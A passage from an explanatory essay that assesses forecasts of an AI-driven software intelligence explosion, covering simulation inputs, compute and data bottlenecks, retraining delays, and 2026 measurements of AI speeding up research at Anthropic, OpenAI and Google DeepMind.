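The worked example starts from today's pace, but replacing the human workforce with AI could raise that pace immediately. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks with an eight-hour limit, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. They therefore estimate that the chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, though they allow for anything from 2 million to 200 million.

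Those millions would have to share the same chips for their experiments, so progress wouldn't speed up in proportion. Davidson and Houlden made the size of this first jump one of the three main inputs to their simulation:

- **Initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to software research.** This is the range for r of 0.4 to 3.6.
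- **Distance to the limits of software.** Efficiency can still improve by a factor of 10 between 6 and 16 times over before nothing is left to gain.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers considered the scenario from the first section, in which there are 30 AIs per person, each 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. They guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so with a fixed stock of chips, a fivefold overall speed-up means software progress ten times as fast. When the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, their average estimate implied software progress 28 times as fast.

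The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency could improve about 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as people do. They add gains beyond the human level, such as better data and learning methods, but say this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the simulation, r falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so progress never becomes infinite in any run.

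The estimates come from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates progress one doubling at a time, and repeats this many times. The estimated probability of a result is the share of runs that produce it. The first section gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%.

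A "year of progress" here means the combined progress from chips and software in a year at the recent rate. Since the simulation keeps chips fixed, each year of progress requires two years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, OpenAI took three years to go from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, a model that reasons through hard problems before answering.

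The 60% figure depends mainly on the initial speed-up in software progress. If software progress became six times as fast and stayed at that pace, one year would bring three years of overall progress. The simulation gives each doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 the same probability, so about 60% of the runs start with a speed-up of at least six. A reader who expects a threefold speed-up should therefore put the chance much lower than 60%, whatever value they expect for r.

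For ten years of progress to happen within one year, software must still be able to improve ten-billion-fold, and either the first jump must be very large or r must stay well above 1 for a long time. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major new method, so a takeoff like the one Byrnes describes lies outside their model.

The researchers' estimate of the first jump also conflicts with a λ of 1.40. At that value, 900 times as much labour would make progress about 14,000 times as fast, far above anything they suggested. An eightfold speed-up implies a λ of only about 0.31. If r is still 1.39, each doubling then takes 94% as long as the last, instead of 76%. Starting from a 4.5-month doubling time, the run to infinity would take more than six years without a first jump, and about nine and a half months with an eightfold jump. On these numbers, the initial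 jump, when AI takes over the research, threatens people's response time more than the feedback loop afterwards.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They assume that nobody pauses to check new systems for safety or legal risk. In the main version, they also assume that AI companies don't have to retrain models from scratch, but their broad conclusion holds when they add retraining.

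Their forecast falls between more extreme ones. The main scenario in *AI 2027* is faster than about 80% of their runs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. In the worked example, software reaches that point after about ten months, when progress is two and a half times as fast as at the start. If acceleration stopped there, progress would be clearly faster than before, but there would be no explosion.

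### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the basic growth equation leaves this out. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each one has a thousandth as much computing power as before. Whether this stops the acceleration depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

Davidson and Houlden use a fairly optimistic formula for research input, L^α · C^(1−α), where L is labour, C is computing power for experiments, and α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures the importance of labour. Extra labour always helps, but by less than it would if computing power grew too. With a fixed stock of chips, the condition for acceleration becomes λα > β. If the 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' model is really the combined effect of labour and computing power growing together, progress would accelerate only if α were above 1.01/1.40,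 or about 0.72.

A less optimistic formula puts a ceiling on what labour can do. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, research input is

(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so even unlimited labour can't raise the input beyond a fixed multiple of its starting value. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, for which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

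A thirtyfold speed-up is still large, but it wouldn't last, because improvements keep getting harder to find and research input can't grow to compensate once it reaches its ceiling. With β at 1.01, software would become about 29 times as efficient in six months, which is nearly two years of progress at a 4.5-month doubling time. By then progress would be back to its pace before automation.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. If it were as low as −0.2, the enormous change in computing power per researcher over the history of AI should have made either labour or computing power a hard limit. Neither has become one, which is one argument against a value that low.

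This argument is weaker if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms make those experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same factor, so the experiments have to grow to stay comparable, and a fixed stock of chips can run no more of them than before. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tested both possibilities with data from four AI laboratories. Labour seemed able to replace computing power when they counted all research computing, but the two seemed to be needed together when they measured computing power relative to the size of the largest models.

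Chan and colleagues conclude from this limited evidence that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this. But researchers sometimes learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models.

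A related problem is that some inventions help much more at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only small ones in small runs. Some past software improvements might therefore have been worth little if companies hadn't also been buying more chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay by Davidson, considers the possibility that algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growth in training compute. That would halve the estimates of r. Chan and colleagues' estimate would fall from 1.39 to 0.69, and even the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would fall from 1.9 to 0.95.

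Davidson accepts that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion, even though he thinks one is likely. But the start of full automation could still be fast. Suppose β is twice as large, which halves r, and automation first makes progress ten times as fast. Software would then make about two years of progress in the first nine and a half months, and after that it would improve more slowly than before automation. People would face a short burst of progress instead of an explosion, but they might still have to respond within months.

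In practice companies would keep adding chips, and AI could help to design and make them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research where progress in one helps the others, in an economy where higher output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, growth reaches infinity within six years. This kind of explosion can happen even if software alone has an r of 1 or less, because the other feedback loops can compensate.

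In Davidson and colleagues' model, tasks that remain hard to automate don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks in AI research will be hard to automate, or how much a few remaining human jobs would slow down the rest.

### Running out of human data

AI companies have trained their models on rapidly growing amounts of data, much of it text from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that by 2028 the supply of this text will be growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. This looks at first like a strong objection to any forecast of faster progress.

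Forethought's essay replies that a software intelligence explosion doesn't need a growing supply of data, because it is a long series of software improvements that each get the same ability from less computing power and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a harder problem. Much of the measured improvement in algorithms may have come from better data, which companies obtain by filtering internet text or paying experts for examples. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build example financial models. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that companies can easily get from people and their work. To go beyond it, AI would have to make better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time.

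This seems possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Programmers can already write tests that an AI passes only by doing better than people. But making better data would take more work than collecting it, so progress would slow as AI passed the ceiling. Davidson thinks the effect may be small, since companies have been approaching the ceiling in many areas for some time without an obvious slowdown.

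His other concern is what he calls the paradigm tax. When AI first matches people at AI research, it will probably still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. It will understand transformers well because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about them. If AI then invents something better, no such material will exist for the new method, so AI might fall behind people at using it even if it matches them at using transformers.

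Adding a few AI-written papers to the training data wouldn't solve this, because today's models learn a concept properly only after seeing it used in many different ways. AI could write a large and varied collection of examples, or find a way to learn from fewer. Either would take time and computing power. The problem would disappear once AI could learn new ideas as efficiently as people do.

Davidson concludes that limits on data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping the acceleration. If every step takes 50% longer, each one is still shorter than the last. In the worked example, the run to infinity would take 25 months instead of 16.65, a useful delay that gives people less than an extra year to respond.

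This reasoning depends on the handicap staying about the same from one step to the next. The handicap could grow if each new method is further from anything people have written about, or if checking answers gets harder as AI improves. With Chan and colleagues' values, the handicap would have to grow by about 31% per doubling of software efficiency to cancel the acceleration. With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, and the λ of about 0.31 that an eightfold first jump implies, growth of less than 4% per doubling would be enough.

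## How much would training time slow a takeoff?

Many software improvements have no effect until a company uses them to train a new model, which takes months. The growth equation leaves out this delay, so every improvement in it speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. If each better AI researcher needs its own training run, the length of the runs limits how fast AI can improve AI.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge dataset. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems, partly through reinforcement learning. Retraining from scratch means repeating both stages.

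### Training runs in 2026

Davidson examined this delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought. In March 2025, Davidson estimated that a leading training run lasted about three months and that leading models came one to two years apart.

Using data on 38 of the largest language models, Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If three-month runs lengthened at that rate, they would last a little over five months by late 2026.

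The gaps between models have shrunk. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later. The gaps inside the company are shorter still. METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic develops its models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026.

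A company can produce a new model every month or two even if each training run takes longer, because it can train several models at once or build more than one from the same pretrained model. Overlapping runs shorten the feedback loop less than one might expect. Suppose each run takes three months. If the company starts a run only when the last one ends, a new idea waits six weeks on average for the next start, so it reaches a finished model after four and a half months. If the company starts a run every month, the average wait falls to two weeks, but the total is still three and a half months. The overlapping runs would also have to share the company's chips.

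Runs are unlikely to keep getting longer, because a company that starts too early commits itself to methods that will soon be out of date. Epoch AI describes a company that wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts later, it can use better chips and algorithms, but it has less time to use them. The best length for the run, L, is

L = 1/g

where g is the growth rate of whatever improves while the company waits. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips give 1.35 times as much computing for the money, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and L is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects actual training runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029.

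The formula also implies that companies should shorten their runs when progress speeds up. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, L would fall to about 32 days.

### Using software gains to shorten training

Davidson made two estimates of how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. The simpler one assumes that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. Five is Davidson's median estimate, and the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

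With retraining, a company has to speed up two steps: finding better software and training a model with it. The five doublings halve the time for the first step. Halving the time for the second takes one more doubling, which the company uses to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle therefore takes six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

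This extra doubling matters most when progress would otherwise accelerate fastest. If the pace of progress would have doubled after one software doubling, retraining raises the requirement to two, so the acceleration takes twice as long. If it would have doubled after ten, retraining raises the requirement to eleven, so the acceleration takes only a tenth longer.

In the example based on Chan and colleagues' values, the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 software doublings. If training time raises that to about 3.6, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the last, instead of 76%, and the time to infinity rises from 16.65 months to about 23. If automation first made progress ten times as fast, the time would rise from 1.7 months to 2.3, giving people less than three extra weeks.

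This estimate assumes that a company can halve the length of a run by halving its computation. It also assumes that training can use many chips at once. Davidson warns that if it can't, retraining could slow an explosion much more. On the other hand, the estimate treats research and training as separate steps, even though researchers can keep improving software while a model trains.

### If automation arrives before training gets shorter

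Davidson's other estimate comes from a spreadsheet and gives much longer delays. In its scenario, a company has just spent 100 days training the first AI that can do all AI research, and software efficiency now doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The company uses half the chips from the training run to look for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI. In the version without retraining, it uses all the chips to look for algorithms, and each discovery helps immediately.

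With retraining, better algorithms make only new training more effective, and the AI has already had 100 days of training. After 60 days, each new unit of computation adds as much to the AI's training as four units did at the start. But the AI's total effective training has risen by only about 60%, because most of it still comes from the original run. Dividing the chips also causes part of the slowdown, because it leaves half as many for research.

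The table gives the number of months from full automation until software efficiency becomes infinite in the spreadsheet.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson labels the first column differently in the 30-day results, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Under that label, a higher number should mean a faster explosion, but the results show the opposite, so the label in the table above is almost certainly right for both sets. Another reason the last row is fast is that software in that case starts by doubling about every two weeks.

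In Davidson's model, retraining roughly triples the length of an explosion that follows a 100-day training run and doubles the length of one that follows a 30-day run. The fastest case with retraining still lasts 3.2 months, so the model doesn't produce a takeoff of only a few weeks if AI has to be retrained.

The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about what happens before full automation. In the simpler one, companies gradually shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheet, the latest run took 100 days even though progress is already ten times as fast. That scenario is more likely if automation comes suddenly and takes companies by surprise.

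If automation is gradual and progress becomes ten times as fast, Epoch AI's formula implies that the best length for a training run would be about a month, so the 30-day results would be the better guide. A sudden breakthrough could leave a company with a three-month run and a longer delay.

### Generation time and the road to infinity

Davidson's spreadsheet can reach infinity because the AI in it benefits from its new training continuously. Companies actually put new models to work one at a time, and Ord shows that these separate steps change the mathematics.

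Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in tenth-of-a-second steps. Equations for continuous change describe this well because the steps are so short, but they can be badly wrong when a step lasts several months.

Let T₁ be the time the first turn of the loop takes, T₂ the time the second takes, and so on. According to Ord's theorem, ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

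- The sum of the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite.
- The sum of the improvements is infinite.

For example, if the first turn takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many turns fit into six months. If turn n instead takes 3/n months (3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on), the turns still shrink toward zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ability then never becomes infinite by a finite date, no matter how much each turn adds.

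Whether ability could reach infinity in a finite time depends surprisingly little on the size of each improvement. If infinitely many generations take a finite total time, the same gain in each one is enough. But if each generation takes at least a week, only 52 fit into a year, so ability stays finite that year even if the gains grow enormously from one generation to the next.

Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the chips they were improving. If their first doubling of chip speed takes two years, they then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, so chip speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, faster thinking wouldn't speed up chip factories by the same factor.

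Ord also uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β in the growth equation, whereas most of the literature uses it for the returns to software research, λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both are about 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' values. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, but their sizes usually differ. If λ were 0.31 and the returns were still 1.39, Ord's exponent would be only about 1.09.

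Generation times depend on what the AI is improving. According to Ord, a loop can take seconds if an AI redesigns the program that organises its work, months if it improves pretraining and decades if it develops a new technology for making chips. AI could shorten many of these loops, but Ord thinks each has some minimum length.

Progress would accelerate while AI keeps making each turn of the loop shorter. Once the turns can't get any shorter, progress could continue at a very fast but steady percentage rate, then slow as software approaches its limits. If the shortest possible turn took one month and each turn doubled software efficiency, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with roughly sixfold at today's pace.

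Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Observers can't tell from the pace of improvement alone how much generation times have shortened, because a company could progress faster either by making larger improvements in each generation or by making similar improvements more often.

### What a fixed delay does

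Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the growth equation:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [k · A(t − D)]^λ

As before, A(t) is the efficiency of the best software at time t. D is the time a company needs to put an improvement to use, and k converts software efficiency into research labour. The difficulty of finding the next idea depends on today's best software, but the researchers looking for it run on the best software from D months ago.

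Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents software efficiency from reaching infinity at a finite date. If the delay is three months, today's software determines the entire research workforce for the next three months, and that workforce can make only finite progress in that time. The same is true of each later three-month period, so efficiency always remains finite, however high the returns to research.

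Growth can still be enormous, because in the long run each delay multiplies the logarithm of A by λ/β. This logarithm measures how many times software has doubled, so the number of doublings itself grows exponentially. With a ratio of 1.39, log A doubles about every 6.4 months if the delay is three months, and about every 2.1 months if it is one month.

This pattern takes a long time to appear. The table shows the equation's results for the earlier period, using a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values, and assuming software hadn't been improving before the start.

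| Months since full automation | Software efficiency, starting at today's pace | Software efficiency, starting ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 30 |
| 9 | 3.1 | about 225 |
| 12 | 4.8 | about 2,800 |

If progress starts at today's pace, the delay reduces the first year's gain in software efficiency from 26-fold to 4.8-fold. That is less than the sixfold gain a steady pace would bring, because the research workforce doesn't grow for the first three months. Progress accelerates later, and software is about 50 times as efficient after two years and nearly 5,000 times after three.

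If automation initially makes progress ten times as fast, software improvement would reach infinity in 1.7 months without the delay from training. With the delay, it never reaches infinity, but software still improves about 2,800-fold in the first year, which would take more than four years at today's pace. People would have much longer than 1.7 months to respond, but most would still find the progress extremely fast.

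Ord gives another example of rapid growth that never reaches infinity. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting level. In the worked example without delays, software improves only 26-fold in its first year, although it reaches infinity less than five months later. Knowing whether a curve reaches infinity is therefore little help in predicting how much change people face in the next year.

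### Ways to improve AI without retraining it

Li and colleagues' theorem applies when every improvement to the research workforce comes after a delay. They note that it doesn't cover systems that also have an immediate feedback loop. Several ways of improving a working AI take far less time than a new pretraining run, and the question is how much better they could make it.

Improvements that make models **cheaper to run** fit the growth equation best, because a company can use them to add AI researchers almost immediately, perhaps on the same day. One method is quantisation, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. But the new researchers are no more capable than the old ones, and changing the model's basic design would usually still require training.

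**Better tools.** An AI can write better instructions for itself, build programs that help it work, or change how its copies divide up a task. Each round of improvement can be very short, but Ord expects the improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. An AI that repeatedly redesigns the program around it may become more useful for a while, but it keeps the weaknesses of the underlying model.

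Post-training has recently brought very large gains, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a fast takeoff needs new pretraining. The evidence comes from perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A lower score means better predictions, and companies use it to track progress in pretraining.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, scores the company's models by the logarithm of their perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to models that reason before answering.

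If AI could repeat that progress ten times as fast, it would take less than four months, without any improvement in pretraining. This is a rough illustration, since post-training also involves long training runs and experiments. Even with these scores, OpenAI could have pretrained new models during those years that were about as good at prediction but cheaper to run. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may also have distorted the comparison.

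Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, while post-training and careful instructions bring them out. If so, post-training alone would eventually run out of abilities to bring out. OpenAI's pretraining scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and its models started producing groundbreaking mathematical results once the score reached about 0.76. But thezvi points out that this doesn't prove better pretraining caused those results, because many parts of AI development were improving at once. Pachocki also accepts that step-by-step reasoning greatly increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity.

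If post-training can keep adding new abilities, AI could improve for months or years between pretraining runs. If post-training mainly brings out existing abilities, it might give a quick burst of progress at the start of a takeoff, and further gains would then depend on the slower pretraining loop.

A burst of progress could be enough to matter. Davidson's calculations leave out gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently, which Forethought lists as a way a very fast takeoff could happen without retraining from scratch. The spreadsheet's 14-week minimum therefore doesn't apply to every possible takeoff.

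A company can use better algorithms to train an equally capable model faster, instead of a more capable one in the same time. Cutting a run from 100 days to a week would require a 14-fold improvement in efficiency, or just under four doublings. Those doublings would take about 17 months at today's pace of one every 4.5 months, or seven to eight weeks at ten times that pace. They wouldn't make the model more capable, but every later run of the same size would take only a week.

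Training time is therefore a weaker safeguard than its current length suggests. A company whose AI had just taken over research could accept somewhat less capable AI for the first few months in exchange for a much faster feedback loop afterwards.

**Continual learning.** Training would still cause a delay even if AI could keep learning as it works, as some researchers hope and as Byrnes's imagined system does. In Davidson's spreadsheet, the AI adds new training to old and benefits from it immediately, but the explosion still takes about three times as long after a 100-day run. This is because the AI needs a great deal of new training to become much better than the original run made it. Byrnes's system would avoid this delay mainly by learning far more efficiently.

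When a new pretraining run becomes necessary, it can include many improvements at once. Pachocki thinks AI could suddenly start making many discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did with open problems in mathematics. If software efficiency doubled every month during a 100-day run, the next run could start with algorithms about ten times as efficient. Waiting for training would then make progress arrive in fewer, larger jumps.

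### Steps that have to happen in order

Even with these shortcuts, some steps in building a model can't start until others have finished. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final run comes at the end of a long process in which companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, test which ideas work and train models they never release.

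Many of these experiments can run at the same time if there are enough chips, but an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it. Final runs use only a minority of the computing power for research and development, so a company might be able to finish one sooner by moving chips to it from experiments. That would leave fewer chips for finding the next improvement.

The final run is a long sequence of small updates, each starting from the model that the last one produced. With more chips, a company can use more data for each update, but beyond a certain point this hardly reduces the number of updates needed. Ten times as many chips therefore wouldn't always cut the length of a run to a tenth. Davidson's simpler estimate leaves out this limit.

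Post-training normally has to wait for pretraining, and testing has to wait for a model to test. In April 2026, aicentral's *The AI Landscape* reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-5.5 in late March and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to release it within weeks. Epoch AI says that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a public announcement. A company can start using a model internally before announcing it, so only part of this wait has to slow the research loop.

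Reinforcement learning can add another delay, which may grow as AI takes on longer tasks. A model that learns by trial and error has to finish an attempt, or at least part of one, before it can learn from the result. If it is learning to run experiments that take a week, a thousand copies can try a thousand experiments at once, but none will have a final result before the week is over.

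## Is AI progress already speeding up?

The growth equation describes a company where AI does all the research. In late 2026, people still direct the work, but AI does a growing share of it, and some companies have begun to measure how much it helps. The most detailed measurement comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

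METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of the change comes from using AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but didn't try Anthropic's unreleased models.

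Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that is easy to grade. METR stressed the uncertainty and said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

Much of the public evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the scores would rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

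The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what METR assumes about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

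The estimate also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though Anthropic's researchers don't agree on the share. If progress is now twice as fast as before and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That slightly understates AI's total effect, since researchers already had some help from it before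 October 2025.

AI mostly contributes by assisting human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but staff described early signs that it soon might.

METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more evidence arrived.

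Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

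Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In August it reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, in the private version of the report Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

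### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic's speed-up may owe more to reasoning models than to AIs doing research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. The acceleration began at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, when AI agents were still too weak to have caused it.

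The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that the speed-up of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models show nothing similar until late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second doubling in the pace of progress, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or more after OpenAI did.

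This explains the timing well, and METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the speed-up now. If both judgements are right, either the other causes have weakened since late 2025 or the pace has risen again during 2026.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that it has risen. The post redraws METR's chart in several ways, and one version that fits well has a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. The author's guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could also be noise.

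Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mention it, and one calls it the biggest factor. METR guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by 50% to 100% a year.

If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising along the new trend line in 2027, but if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the line should get steeper again. METR's main analysis has only one change of slope, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

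### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures AI use but does not estimate overall progress. Until June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000.

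Those agents don't amount to three extra researchers per person, because running time doesn't measure how much they achieve. In the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what the agents produce, and people choose the research priorities and judge the results.

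OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company warns that its computing power has also grown a lot, so AI is not the only cause of the increase. It expects overall progress to rise less than these measures, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It still believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research.

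OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that its progress hadn't sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

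A few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements can be true if improvements are getting harder to find, because AI could then supply much of the extra effort needed to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "recursive self-improvement" in its broadest sense.

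A steady pace at Google DeepMind is evidence against the idea that a company speeds up in proportion to how much of its code AI writes. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or it may have had more to gain from methods its rivals had already adopted.

### Eight times the code

The most dramatic-sounding figures measure only parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

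A large speed-up in one part of a job can bring a much smaller speed-up overall. Suppose programming takes half of the time in a research project, and AI makes it 12 times as fast. The other half of the work still takes as long as before, so the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. To get a threefold speed-up, AI would have to make about three quarters of the work 12 times as fast.

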